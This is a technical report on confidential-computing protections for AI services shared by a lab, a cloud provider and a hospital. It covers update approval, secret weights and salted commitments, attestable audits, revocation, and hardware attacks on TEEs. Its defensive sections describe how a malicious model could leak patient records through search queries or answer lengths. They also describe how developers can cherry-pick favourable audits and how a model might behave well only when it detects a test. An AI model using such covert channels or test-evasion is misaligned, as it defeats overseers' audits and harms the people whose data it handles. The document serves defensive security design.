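PALÆMON has an optional strict mode that stops anyone from restoring an old copy of a program's files. The machine-learning company wanted to limit how many models a customer could make, and without this kind of protection a customer could have reset the count by restoring old files. In strict mode, a program that crashes without reporting the state of its files can't restart until the board approves a policy change, so a power cut on a Sunday could keep the service down until Monday.

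Parties may also disagree about a change itself, for example over whether outdated firmware is still acceptable. Their contract has to cover what happens until they agree. If the old release keeps running, the party that prefers it has little reason to compromise. If the service stops, the party that needs it least has the most bargaining power.

The power to block a change is worth money even to a party with no security concern. Suppose a stoppage costs the cloud company $50,000 a day and the hospital $5,000. The hospital could refuse to sign a harmless patch until it got a discount, and nobody could tell from its vote alone whether the objection was honest. The cloud company might agree because waiting would cost more than the discount.

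Requiring consent only from parties at risk gives the hospital fewer opportunities to hold out. The parties can also agree in advance on the tests a release must pass and set their approval services to accept any release that passes them. To hold out, a party would then have to override its own service, and the others would see the refusal in a record of votes like CCF's. Separate policies limit the hospital's power further, since it can block only the use of its own records. None of these measures removes the laboratory's bargaining power, because the service cannot run the model without its weights.

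### Emergency changes

When attackers are already using a flaw, even a day may be too long to wait for approval. If each of three parties has an independent 50% chance of approving a change within an hour, all three do so 12.5% of the time and at least two do so 50% of the time. SCONE's owner override avoids this delay, but it also lets the owner approve any code at any time.

Letting one party restrict the list in an emergency is safer than letting it add to the list. In MarbleRun, a user with the right role can raise a package's minimum version alone, which prevents older releases from starting. At worst, that user could raise the minimum above every existing version, and the service would fail at its next restart without leaking anyone's secrets. In PALÆMON, the supplier of a shared component can withdraw an unsafe version, and every policy that imports the supplier's list then rejects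 that version.

Blocking the flawed release may leave the hospital with no service. The parties can approve a fallback in advance, perhaps a slower program with fewer features. PALÆMON's policies can list several measurements, so the operator could switch to the fallback without a vote. The fallback should share as little code as possible with the normal release, or it may contain the same flaw.

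Sometimes only new code will fix the problem. Ripple's *Policy reference*, written for a system that manages digital assets, recommends that emergency rules cover few types of action and require a high quorum. There is less time to collect signatures in an emergency, but the high quorum discourages people from calling an ordinary change an emergency. For the hospital's service, the laboratory and the hospital could each keep several signers on call and still require both organisations to approve.

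A compulsory waiting period prevents the parties from releasing an urgent patch quickly. If dstack's contract imposes a two-day delay, the patch waits two days even if everyone signs it in the first hour. Phala's documentation says that a group can shorten the delay, but that change must first wait out the existing delay. The parties therefore need to set up a faster route before an urgent patch comes up.

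### Approvers who cannot judge the code

A signature adds little security if the signer does not understand the change. Suppose a careful reviewer has a 50% chance of finding a hidden fault. If three reviewers examine the code independently, they all miss it 12.5% of the time. If two of them sign without reading the code, the chance of missing the fault rises to 50%, even though the release still has three signatures.

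Existing systems do little to ensure that people understand the changes they approve. A user can download a manifest from Edgeless Systems' Coordinator and upload it again without reading it, although the company says that uploading the same manifest proves that the user knows its contents and agrees with them. Microsoft supplies a template for building a CCF ballot that checks whether a proposal exactly matches an expected text. This protects a member from voting for the wrong proposal but does not help the member decide whether the expected one is safe. PALÆMON advises that human approvers use biometric identification, which confirms who approved a change but not whether they understood it.

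The hospital can give its vote to someone better qualified. A PALÆMON board can include an organisation that validates software, and SCONE also allows automated checkers. In Google's Confidential Space, a data owner can list an auditor's signing key in its policy instead of individual hashes.

Automated checks work well for narrow questions, such as whether a program matches its source code or contacts only permitted addresses. They are less reliable at finding a back door disguised as an ordinary feature. Delegation also reduces the number of independent reviews if several parties choose the same auditor. When the laboratory and the hospital both rely on one firm, both will approve a faulty change if the firm misses the fault.

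### From a few institutions to millions of users

Joint approval is practical for a laboratory, a cloud company and one hospital. With ten hospitals there are 12 approvers, and if each has a 0.9 chance of approving within a day, all 12 will do so only 28% of the time. After two days the figure is 89%, so a group willing to wait that long could still manage if nobody objected.

A consumer service could not rely on every user to approve each update. Even if each of a million users had a 99.9999% chance of approving an update in time, the chance that all of them would do so is only about 37%. Apple avoids this problem by approving every release itself. A majority vote would also avoid it, but most people would not vote, so a small organised group could decide the result. The majority could also accept a release that exposed everyone else. Phala lets an application's owner hand control to a decentralised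 autonomous organisation, a group that governs itself through smart contracts. Such groups often give votes to whoever holds a digital token, which would let an attacker buy influence over the code.

It is more realistic for representatives, such as a consumer organisation or an auditor, to hold a veto on behalf of users than for every user to approve each change. The number of approvals would then depend on the number of representatives. SCONE makes this easier to manage because many policies can import the same approval rule from one place. Each user's device would check that the rule was in force and that the release had the required signatures.

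Users who disagree about whom to trust could choose different auditors. As in Confidential Space, each auditor's refusal would then affect only the users who chose that auditor. But each refusal could leave the operator with another old release to maintain, so the operator could support only a few auditors.

When a representative, such as an auditor, approves changes on users' behalf, users lose part of what joint approval promised, because they consent only to the representative and not to each change. The value of that consent depends on who appoints the representative. If the operator can dismiss an auditor for refusing to sign, the auditor has no real veto. The approval rule should therefore require the consent of someone independent of the operator before anyone can replace the auditor.

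## Whether users can rely on a model whose weights and hash are secret

An audit of the serving code does not show which model reads the patients' records, because the code loads the weights after the TEE starts and the laboratory may refuse to publish even a hash of them.

How much this secrecy matters depends on what the hospital needs to know. The hospital wants its records to stay private, and the right serving code can keep them private with almost any model. It may also want proof that the answers come from the model it tested or paid for, which requires some link to the model's identity.

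### Why an owner might hide a hash

A hash reveals very little about a model. In an example from Tinfoil (2026), 140 gigabytes of weights have a 32-byte hash, from which nobody could recover the weights. The hash doesn't reveal the model's size, design or training data either.

Owners explain why they hide weights. Bicakci, for example, argues that a public agency should keep its grant-scoring model secret so that applicants can't tailor proposals to it. But no owner appears to have said publicly why it hides a hash, so the reasons below are inferences.

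A published hash would let anyone confirm a suspected copy of a model, provided the copy is exact. A buyer of stolen weights could hash the file and compare the result, so the laboratory would in effect be authenticating them for the thief. The same comparison would expose a company that sold a freely available model as its own work.

If a bank's assistant and a hospital's assistant report the same hash, outsiders can also tell that they use the same model. Two draft technical standards recognise related risks. *AIR v1* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a signed receipt for every answer and warns that a stable model identifier lets observers link receipts. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026) warns that details such as the training region and permitted interfaces could identify a private model even if its name is obscured.

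Finally, a hash would reveal unannounced changes to the model. Tinfoil notes that customers often report varying performance from supposedly the same model. The provider may have switched to a quantised version, which stores each weight with fewer bits and costs less to run. A laboratory may have an innocent reason to hide its release schedule from competitors, but the hospital would still reasonably want to know when the model changes.

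Meta publishes the model for one of its products but not for another. According to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box*, the log for its WhatsApp service classes binaries as auditable, but models and system prompts as private. For a scam detector that runs on users' own devices, Meta publishes the weights and logs every version so that researchers can verify that the model looks only for scams. One likely reason for the difference is that a model on millions of phones is hard to keep secret.

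### Whether code can protect prompts from any model

The generic program that Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend treats the weights as data. The weights determine which words the model produces, but only the code can open a network connection or write a file. In their design, the TEE can communicate only through one predefined tunnel to the host, so an auditor has only one channel to examine.

The property that the hospital needs can be stated exactly. Let w be the weights, x a prompt, and L(w, x) everything that anyone except the user can learn from the service's behaviour. The code protects prompts from every possible model if

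L(w, x) = L(w, x′) for all w, x and x′

In other words, outsiders learn the same thing whatever the prompt was, even if the laboratory chose the weights maliciously. If a hospital's auditor has established this, the hospital can keep its records private without knowing w. However, several common features of AI services violate this condition.

#### Weight files that contain code

Trail of Bits' audit, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026), also found that the language-model servers stored and loaded models as pickle files. Pickle is a Python file format that can contain instructions that run when a program loads the file. A laboratory could therefore hide a program in a file that is supposed to contain only weights, and the measurement of the serving code would not change.

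Trail of Bits rated this finding as informational. It would be far more serious for a hospital whose service loads a secret file from a laboratory it doesn't trust. The remedy is to accept only a format such as SafeTensors, which holds numbers and descriptive text, and to have the auditor confirm that the loader rejects everything else.

A secret architecture causes a similar problem. If the laboratory supplies the model's structure as program code, the loader has to run code that the hospital's auditor has not read. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) propose running such code in a sandbox, a restricted area inside the TEE. They note that the sandbox is unnecessary if the structure is public and only the weights are secret.

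#### Models that can call outside tools

Suppose the service lets the model search the web. The laboratory could train the model to put a patient's name into a search query whenever a record mentions a certain diagnosis. The serving code would send the query as designed, so an audit of the code would find nothing wrong.

The model could leak records even if free text were banned from its queries. If it may only choose which of 1,024 approved web pages to open, each choice can still send 10 bits of information (2^10 = 1,024) to whoever runs the website. The hospital can avoid this by switching tools off, running them inside the TEE or permitting only destinations that it would trust with the records.

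#### Answer lengths and leftover data

Trail of Bits also found that Meta's service did not mask the size of the model's output, and rated this a low-severity problem. A malicious model could exploit the problem by ending each answer at one of 256 agreed lengths, so that each answer carried 8 bits. Five answers could send a ten-digit patient number to someone who saw only encrypted traffic. The fixed-size padding described earlier would also close this channel, although response times need similar treatment.

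A model could also pass information to a later user if the service kept any of the first user's data. Schnabl and colleagues prevent this by giving each session a fresh virtual machine with empty memory and no permanent storage.

A service that only reads and writes text can come close to meeting all these conditions, but an agent with open web access cannot. The hospital also can't assume the loader is generic. In NVIDIA's design, for example, the model provider supplies the whole guest image.

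#### When several parties share a model

The argument for generic code assumes that the answer goes back to the person who supplied the data. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) studies cases in which it goes to someone else. In one example, Alice holds a confidential medical note, and Bob asks whether the symptoms it describes fit a particular heart condition. Bob should learn the answer but not the patient's details.

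A TEE hides the computation but can't stop the model from quoting the note to Bob. Duddu and He therefore retrain the model to resist requests for sensitive text and add a monitor that rewrites answers that still reveal it. They report negligible leakage and a drop of less than six percentage points on other tasks.

In this design, the weights are part of the privacy protection. If someone swapped in the original model, the serving code would stay the same but Alice would lose one of her two defences. She therefore needs to know which model is running, even if she cares only about confidentiality.

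### Linking the running model to its identity

Tinfoil's Modelwrap ties the weights to the launch measurement with the same kind of hash tree that release logs use:

1. Modelwrap packages the weights and configuration files, splits the package into 4-kilobyte blocks and computes the root hash of the tree.
2. The operator puts the root hash in the operating system's start-up settings, which the hardware measures.
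3. Each time the inference server reads a block, the operating system checks it against the root and returns an error if anything has changed.

Tinfoil found that the tree adds about 0.8% to the size of the package. Packaging a 183-gigabyte model took just over four minutes, and loading a model from disk took about 80% longer with the checks. Once the weights are in the GPU's memory, the model runs at full speed.

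For a private model, the laboratory computes the root hash, and users can see that it stays the same without seeing the weights. Because users see the hash, the owner may still worry that it could be used to identify copies of the model or link its deployments. Modelwrap packages files reproducibly, so someone with stolen weights and the matching configuration could package them the same way and compare the resulting hash with the one users see.

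Tsyrulnikov points out that even a correct hash identifies only the stored files, not the exact computation, because the server may quantise the weights after loading them. The hospital's auditor has to check the serving code and its settings for this. Like a measurement of code, the hash also guarantees nothing about behaviour, and it helps only a user who has a trustworthy value to compare it with.

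Messous and colleagues suggest giving proprietary weights an identifier that a verifier can match to a signed endorsement from the provider. The owner then does not have to publish a hash, but the user has to rely on the provider's endorsement.

### A commitment that hides the hash

A salted commitment lets the laboratory keep the hash secret and still prove that the model has not changed. Let h be the weight hash and r a long random number, the salt. The commitment is

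C = H(r, h)

where H is a cryptographic hash function. It would work as follows:

1. The laboratory chooses r and sends it to the TEE along with the key to the weights.
2. The serving code hashes the weights that it loads to get h, computes C and includes C in the attestation evidence.
3. The hospital's client stores C and compares it with the value in later sessions.

The serving code must compute C itself. If the laboratory supplied the value, C would prove only that the laboratory had sent the same number again.

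Someone with a suspected copy of the model can compute its hash but can't check that hash against C without knowing r. An attacker could try every four-digit r in 10,000 attempts at most, but a random 256-bit r has 2^256 possible values.

If C stays the same, so do the weights, because nobody can feasibly find a different pair of weights and r that gives the same C. But a new r changes C even if the weights are identical. If the laboratory chose a new r at every restart, it would appear open, but the hospital could not tell from C whether the weights had changed. The hospital should therefore insist that r stay fixed until the model changes, and treat every new C as a new model.

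The laboratory can give each customer a different r, which prevents customers from telling whether they share a model, so it could quietly give one hospital an inferior version. A small public program in a TEE could solve this by taking h and the two customers' salts from the laboratory and reporting only whether the two commitments contain the same hash. Imamura uses the term Confidential Computing Proof for evidence produced when a known program checks a secret inside a TEE and the hardware attests to the result.

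#### Who may open the commitment

Anyone who has r and h can recompute C and confirm what it contains. Tsyrulnikov writes that adding a secret salt to hashes of prompts and answers stops outsiders from guessing the content, but also means that only people with the salt can check the content against the hash.

For weights, the natural choice is an auditor who has tested the model. The laboratory gives the auditor r, and the auditor computes h from the file it tested and tells the hospital whether r and h produce C. The laboratory has to trust the auditor to keep h confidential, because the auditor could use it to recognise copies of the model indefinitely. The auditor should also keep a copy of r, or the laboratory could claim during a dispute that it had lost it.

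### Certificates for secret code and secret models

A commitment can show that a model has not changed, but not that it is good. The design in *Attestable Audit*, by Imamura, assumes that the developer may lie and lets users learn the results of tests on material they never see.

It is easiest to follow for secret serving code. Two public programs run in TEEs. The builder compiles the secret source, as in the attestable builds of Hugenroth and colleagues described earlier, and the auditor program tests the same source. The full procedure has seven steps:

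1. The developer runs the source through both programs. The builder's certificate contains a hash of the source, a hash of the build settings and the measurement of the finished binary. The auditor program's certificate contains the same two hashes, the test settings and the verdict.
2. The developer deploys the binary.
3. The developer sends both certificates to the hospital's verifier.
4. The running service proves its measurement, m, by ordinary attestation.
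5. The verifier works out what the public builder's measurement should be and checks that a genuine copy issued the first certificate.
6. It does the same for the auditor program and the second certificate.
7. It checks that the two certificates belong together and match the running service.

Write s for the hash of the source, b for the hash of the build settings and m_B for the measurement of the binary. The last step then requires

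s(build) = s(audit), b(build) = b(audit) and m_B = m

If the developer tested clean code and built something else, the source hashes would differ. If it built the clean code but ran another program, m_B would not equal m. The hospital learns the verdict without seeing the source or the binary, and the build does not have to be reproducible. The builder and the auditor program must be open to inspection, because otherwise the hospital would only be trusting a different supplier.

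One suitable test traces whether confidential inputs can reach an untrusted output, which is what the hospital most wants to know about closed serving code. How much a pass shows depends on the test. A formal proof can establish a property under stated assumptions, whereas fuzzing, which feeds a program many unusual inputs, shows only that no failure appeared during that run.

#### What the prototype does

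Imamura's prototype covers only part of this design. It runs on Intel's SGX, checks a Python script's syntax and scans the script with Bandit, a tool that looks for common security mistakes. It issues a signed certificate containing the results and the script's hash. The prototype does not build software, join two certificates or test a model. It shows that the hardware can link a test result to a secret file, but a scanner like Bandit would probably miss a carefully disguised back door.

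Where the tests run also matters. Imamura cites TEE.fail, an attack that extracts signing keys from current TEEs with equipment costing less than $1,000. A developer that ran the auditor program in its own building could use such a key to forge a pass. The paper therefore recommends a neutral host, such as a cloud company with no stake in the result.

#### Showing only the favourable audits

A developer can run many audits and show the hospital only the ones that went well. Suppose a bad program has a 10% chance of passing a test that involves some randomness, such as a review by an AI model. If the developer runs the test 20 times, the chance of at least one pass is

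1 − 0.9^20 = 88%

Every certificate would be genuine. Imamura advises users to specify the audit settings they require instead of accepting whatever the developer presents. This helps most if the settings fix any random choices, so repeating the test gives the same result. For other tests, the hospital could require the auditor program to record the start of each run in a public log before the developer can know the outcome, so that any missing result would be visible.

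#### Applying the method to weights

For a secret model, Imamura treats the weight file as the source and leaves out the builder. The auditor program runs a benchmark on the model, such as a test of its resistance to malicious instructions, and certifies the score together with the weight hash. An open-source inference server then hashes the weights it loads and includes that hash in its evidence. If the two hashes match, the hospital knows that the model answering its prompts is the one that received the certified score.

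The hospital sees the weight hash in this version, but it does not need to. The auditor program and the server could both report the commitment C, computed with the same r, and the hospital could check that the two values match. This would keep the score verifiable and the hash secret, though the paper does not propose it.

### What a tested version costs

*Attestable Audits*, the similarly named design by Schnabl and colleagues, is more advanced on the model side. It has a working prototype, and it also lets the auditor keep its test questions secret, so the laboratory cannot train its model on them. The design uses three protocols:

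1. In the optional preparation stage, a TEE makes a smaller, quantised copy of the model and certifies that it came from the original.
2. In the audit, the laboratory sends the encrypted model to a TEE, and the auditor sends the encrypted questions and test program. The TEE runs the test and publishes the score in a transparency log, bound to hashes of the model and the test.
3. During use, the TEE refuses to load a model whose hash does not match the audit. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the score.

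A user who receives a harmful answer can show that statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something. Hiding an unfavourable result is also harder than in Imamura's design, because the auditor takes part in the test and would notice a missing score.

Schnabl and colleagues tested the approach on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. The enclaves could not use a GPU, so the researchers ran a version with 4 bits per weight on CPUs and compared it with a 16-bit version on a GPU, using 500 prompts for each benchmark.

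| | Enclave, 4 processor cores | No enclave, 4 processor cores | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on general-knowledge questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The paper puts the cost at 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but that ratio corresponds to running on the processor without an enclave. At the prices in the table, running inside the enclave cost about 48 times as much as using the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as low as five times with GPUs that support confidential computing. A laboratory could accept a high cost for an occasional audit, but not for serving every prompt.

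The accuracy figures point to a more lasting problem. The paper suggests that a laboratory could audit the small copy and deploy the full model, treating the copy's score as an approximation of the full model's. Here the two versions differed by 7.5 percentage points, partly because the GPU version also had a different context size. A hospital should therefore ask for a score from the version it will use. If that is impossible, the signed record proposed in a draft standard by Sharif would at least provide more information, because it ties a quantised model to its original and states the error in each layer.

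An attested score also can't rule out that a model behaves well only when it detects a test. Secret questions make a test harder to detect, but the TEE proves only that the test ran correctly.

### Letting an appeals board check a secret model

Bicakci applies similar ideas to grant applications. The agency keeps its model and scoring rubric secret, and a TEE produces a signed record for each application. The record links hashes of the original file, the cleaned-up text and the evaluation to the measurement of the model and rubric.

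An appeals board can compare this record with a reference manifest, a public document in which the agency committed in advance to the hashes of the approved model, rubric, prompt template and software. A match shows that the agency used the declared model on the applicant's actual file and that nobody altered the score afterwards, but not that the score was fair. Bicakci sees a conflict of interest in the agency maintaining its own manifest and would prefer an independent custodian.

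The manifest needs salted commitments more than a list of weight hashes does, because a rubric is short enough to guess. Suppose an applicant knows the text of a rubric with five criteria, but not how much each criterion counts. If the percentages are nonzero multiples of 5 that add up to 100, there are only 3,876 possibilities. A computer could hash them all in well under a second and find the one that matches the manifest. In general, according to Imamura, a hash hides its content only if the content is too unpredictable to guess.

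### What a hospital can find out without the hash

Users can also test a secret model by asking it questions. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) gained access to Apple's server model beyond its intended uses, benchmarked it independently and published their tools. A hospital could repeat a fixed set of questions every month to look for changes.

Such tests detect large changes more easily than small ones. Suppose a model's true accuracy falls from 90% to 87%. With 500 separate questions in each test, the standard error of the difference is about 2 percentage points, so a 3-point drop could easily be due to chance. With 5,000 questions, the standard error is about 0.6 points, and a drop of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. Neither test is likely to detect a model that gives bad answers only when a rare phrase appears.

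| What the hospital wants to know | What it can check without the hash | What it still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model leak the records? | Whether the approved code limits every model to padded text answers | The code auditor and the hardware |
| Is it the same model as last month? | Whether C has stayed the same | The code auditor and the hardware |
| Is it the version that passed a test? | Whether the certificate and the running service contain the same C | Whoever chose the tests, and the owner if it could hide failures |
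| Is it the model that the laboratory advertised? | Very little, unless someone opens the commitment | The laboratory, or an auditor who has r and h |
| Are its answers good enough for patients? | Its performance on the hospital's own questions | Its behaviour in cases that nobody tested |

An auditor can sometimes examine material that is withheld from the public. For example, NCC Group (2025) reviewed WhatsApp's message summaries for Meta, and the scope included the choice of language model, the system prompts and the transparency proofs for those prompts. The hospital could ask for a similar review of a secret model and have the auditor sign the commitment C. If the laboratory refuses to provide even a commitment, the hospital can still protect its records with generic code, but it must rely on its own tests and the laboratory's promise about which model is answering.

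## Withdrawing software and hardware that one party no longer trusts

A hospital's checks on the code and the model reflect only what people knew at the time. If someone later finds a flaw in an approved release, or in the processor it runs on, at least one party will want the flawed release or processor removed from the approved list.

When the parties disagree about adding a release, the old one usually keeps running and little changes. A release that one party wants to withdraw, however, continues to handle secrets that it may leak until they settle the dispute. The party at risk wants it removed at once, but the operator may have no approved replacement, as when removing R2 left the three lists with no release in common.

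The party that withdraws software or hardware may not be the one harmed. If a laboratory stops issuing keys in order to protect its model weights, every hospital that uses the service loses access to it.

### Old releases that can still obtain keys

An attacker can still exploit a flawed release after it has been shut down, as long as the key service accepts it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that the program image is normally not secret, so an attacker who controls the cloud company's machines can keep a copy. Months later, the attacker can use that copy in the "bring your own vulnerable enclave" attack described earlier.

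The hospital faces the same danger if its client still accepts the old measurement, because the attacker can direct the client's connection to a machine that runs the old release. There are four main remedies, and none of them can retrieve a secret that has already leaked:

| Remedy | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the measurement from the key policy | New copies of the release can't obtain the key | Running copies already have the key |
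| Raising the minimum version | No older release can obtain the key | Running copies, and forged evidence that states a false version |
| Short-lived authorisation | Running copies stop when their permission expires | An attacker who has copied the key can ignore the expiry |
| Key rotation | The old key can't open newly encrypted files | The old key still opens old encrypted files |

Removing a release's measurement from the policy is the most direct remedy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise doing this for every release the operator retires, with extra care if the reason is a security flaw. Someone has to remove the measurement from the laboratory's key service and from every hospital's client, and it is easy to miss one. Setting a minimum version is safer in this respect, because one change excludes every older release.

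But a minimum firmware version only works if the chip reports its version correctly. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. These chips derive their evidence-signing keys from that secret and the firmware version, so anyone who has the secret can compute the key for a newer version and sign evidence that meets the minimum.

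Short-lived authorisation, such as the renewals in the Weight Custody Manifest, can stop copies that are already running. If permission lasts six hours, a machine that renewed it just before the withdrawal can keep running for almost six hours. Expiry works well for a forgotten server that still behaves correctly, but an attacker who controls the flawed release can prevent that release from wiping the key.

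Key rotation protects a laboratory's next model much better than its current one. Under envelope encryption, the key service can quickly replace the outer key because it only has to re-encrypt a short inner key. This does not stop a thief who took the inner key, which decrypts the weights directly. The laboratory can re-encrypt the weights under a new inner key, but the old key still decrypts any encrypted copy that the thief saved earlier.

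Pattern Labs and Anthropic also advise against using the same key to protect too many copies of a model. Separate keys would help the laboratory trace a leak to one deployment, but they would not limit the loss much, because a thief needs only one copy to get the weights.

The hospital can use a new key for every session, so a leaked key exposes only that session's records. Once a flawed release has leaked a prompt, however, the hospital can only find out whose records were in it and tell those people. To do this, it needs to know which release handled each request, so it should keep the attestation record from every session.

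### When the cloud's firmware is out of date

Firmware can cause the same conflict, and the party at risk usually can't update it. A study from November 2026 met this problem on a commercial cloud. Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, built a service around a public model, Qwen3-0.6B, and a secret LoRA adapter. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that adjusts a model for one task, in this case extracting hotel and restaurant requirements from conversations. For an input h, each adapted part of the model computes

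f(h) = W₀h + (α/r) × B(Ah)

W₀ contains the public weights, and A and B contain the secret ones. The adapter's size depends on r, and α/r scales its effect.

Three parties take part. The adapter's owner holds the key to the encrypted adapter, the client holds the conversations, and a cloud operator supplies a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX. The owner and the client jointly define the approved service, but each applies its own policy over its own connection. Each releases its secret only if four conditions hold:

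- The evidence has a valid signature and certificate chain.
- The party's policy accepts the state of the platform, including its firmware.
- The measurements match the approved application.
- The evidence belongs to this connection, which the party confirms from its own random challenge and the connection's public key.

The operator approves neither decision. This is the arrangement of separate policies described earlier, with the owner in place of the laboratory and the client in place of the hospital.

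#### What the experiments found

Li and colleagues started the approved system three times, and both parties' checks passed each time. They then changed the program but kept its name, and in another test changed the start-up settings. The checks rejected both versions before either party sent a secret. The verifier also rejected all 18 altered versions of the data that ties evidence to a connection.

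Another experiment tested whether the service uses the same files it checked. The researchers replaced the public model's weights between checking and loading. A loader that reopened the file used the replacement, and all 180 outputs changed. A loader that kept the checked data in memory gave the original output all 180 times. Both loaders were safe on a read-only system image, where nobody could replace the file.

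Switching the adapter off changed the output in all 144 comparisons, and setting its strength to zero gave the same output as switching it off.

For the main quality test, the researchers used 400 conversations and counted an answer as correct only if every detail was right:

| Version | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Adapter on a graphics processor, without the protected service | 62.00% |
| Adapter on the TDX machine, called directly | 60.00% |
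| Adapter on the TDX machine, through the protected service | 60.00% |
| Public model with three examples in the prompt, no adapter | 14.25% |

The two TDX versions produced identical text for all 400 conversations. Across 12 restarts, the protected service took 0.94% longer than direct calls, with a 95% interval of 0.64% to 1.26%. Opening a connection took a median of 0.139 seconds, about half of it for attestation.

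The 0.94% overhead comes only from the service around the model. Both versions ran inside the same protected machine, so the figure excludes the overhead of the protected machine itself. The model was also very small and ran on a processor without a GPU, so the result is weak evidence of the overhead for a large commercial model.

#### The policy that the platform could not meet

A verifier compares a machine's firmware with data from the chip maker. Intel publishes this data along with lists of revoked certificates. Li and colleagues' strict policy required the status UpToDate, but the cloud platform's status was OutOfDate, so the policy rejected all six pieces of evidence in the researchers' tests.

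Li and colleagues therefore wrote a second policy that accepted the outdated status but kept the other checks, including those for revoked certificates and debug mode. Under the strict policy, the service would have had no users, and all the successful runs used the second one. They report the exception openly, and it doesn't undermine their results on tampering or output quality.

A real laboratory or hospital would face the same choice, because only the cloud company can install new firmware. It could refuse the service until the cloud company updated the firmware, or accept firmware that is unsafe under its own policy. An exception should at least specify the permitted version and an end date. A general rule that accepts OutOfDate would also admit firmware with much worse flaws.

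The study's design also shows that approval is hard to withdraw. The model owner sends its key once, and the service keeps the model loaded for later clients. If the owner later tightened its policy, it could refuse the key to new machines, but the machine already running the model would still have it. Li and colleagues leave updates to future work, but suggest that both parties approve each new version separately and that the old version's authorisation be withdrawn in coordination with the requests it is still handling.

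### Physical attacks

Up-to-date firmware does not protect against someone who can open the server. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports on the first. KU Leuven, a Belgian university, describes another, Battering RAM, which its researchers developed with the University of Birmingham. Both attacks worked on servers with older DDR4 memory.

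*Poster* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarises the third attack, TEE.fail, which works on the DDR5 memory in current servers. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a cheaper DDR5 attack.

| Attack | Cost of equipment | Access needed | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Physical access to the server | The key that signs SGX evidence |
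| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Limited physical access to the motherboard | Protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Physical access and control of the operating system | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys inside an AMD protected machine |
| DDRop | $159 in parts | One brief visit and control of the server's software | Protected memory under TDX, and the means to forge TDX measurements |

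Schneier (2025) reports in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEE.fail takes about three minutes. Chuang and colleagues extracted the Intel key from a machine with the status UpToDate, so the strict policy in the LoRA study would have accepted that machine's evidence. They also used evidence from a different computer to pass NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU work with no protection.

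DDRop changes the contents of memory, whereas the earlier DDR5 attacks could only observe them. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers could read another customer's protected memory only in TDX's default mode. An optional stronger mode blocks this, but De Meulemeester and colleagues report that attackers can still forge the launch measurement of a machine they control. A hospital's client would then accept a backdoored program as the approved release.

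The chip makers do not regard these attacks as theirs to fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) calls all three 2025 attacks out of scope, and Chuang and colleagues report that Intel says no update can change how its current processors encrypt memory. SecurityWeek reported that AMD also placed Battering RAM outside its threat model, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail. Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* says NVIDIA acknowledged the TEE.fail findings.

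Later attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP need no physical access. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes one that lets a malicious host read and change protected memory or forge attestation reports. *SKYFALL* describes another that recovers data from a protected machine through traces left in the processor's cache. Vendors can often fix such flaws with new firmware, but each fix leaves existing machines out of date until the operator installs it.

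#### When the operator is the suspect

Chip makers design server TEEs for data centres and rely on the operator to keep intruders away from the machines. But as Chuang and colleagues point out, many services use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator. In the hospital's case, the guards who can keep strangers out work for the cloud company, which the hospital wanted protection from.

An attacker could gain access even if the cloud company as a whole is honest. The routes De Meulemeester and colleagues list include a rogue technician, tampering during delivery and an order from law enforcement. A laboratory's weights are in more danger on a customer's premises, where the staff have unlimited time with the machine. A hospital's records are at less risk when it runs the service on its own premises, because nobody else handles the server.

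A careful operator can't fully solve the problem either. WireTap's researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that a stolen key lets an attacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while running code unprotected. The attacker can buy one server and extract its key at home. A client or key service that accepts evidence from any genuine chip is therefore exposed even if the cloud company's own machines are untouched.

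The attacker still has to redirect the victim's connection to the false machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar on attacks that silently divert connections from a legitimate server to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying evidence to a connection, and none prevented a related relay attack. Such attacks are hard to prevent partly because the evidence shows what software is running but not where.

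### Requiring a particular machine in a known place

Some parties now require proof of which machine they are dealing with as well as proof of its software. Apple's ledger of approved servers does this for its own service. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposes a version that any organisation could use:

1. The organisation reads the unique ID of each processor from data signed by the chip maker.
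2. It issues a certificate that says the processor with this ID is under its management.
3. The hospital's client carries out ordinary attestation, then checks that the ID in the evidence matches the certificate.

Someone who extracts a key from their own server can forge evidence, but the chip maker's certificate ties that key to their processor. The organisation has not issued a certificate for that processor, so the client refuses the connection. In Sakurai's prototype, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds.

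Several other schemes have the same aim but rely on different parties:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that manages machines | Depends on that organisation's physical security |
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud provider registered with AMD | Covers only SEV-SNP |
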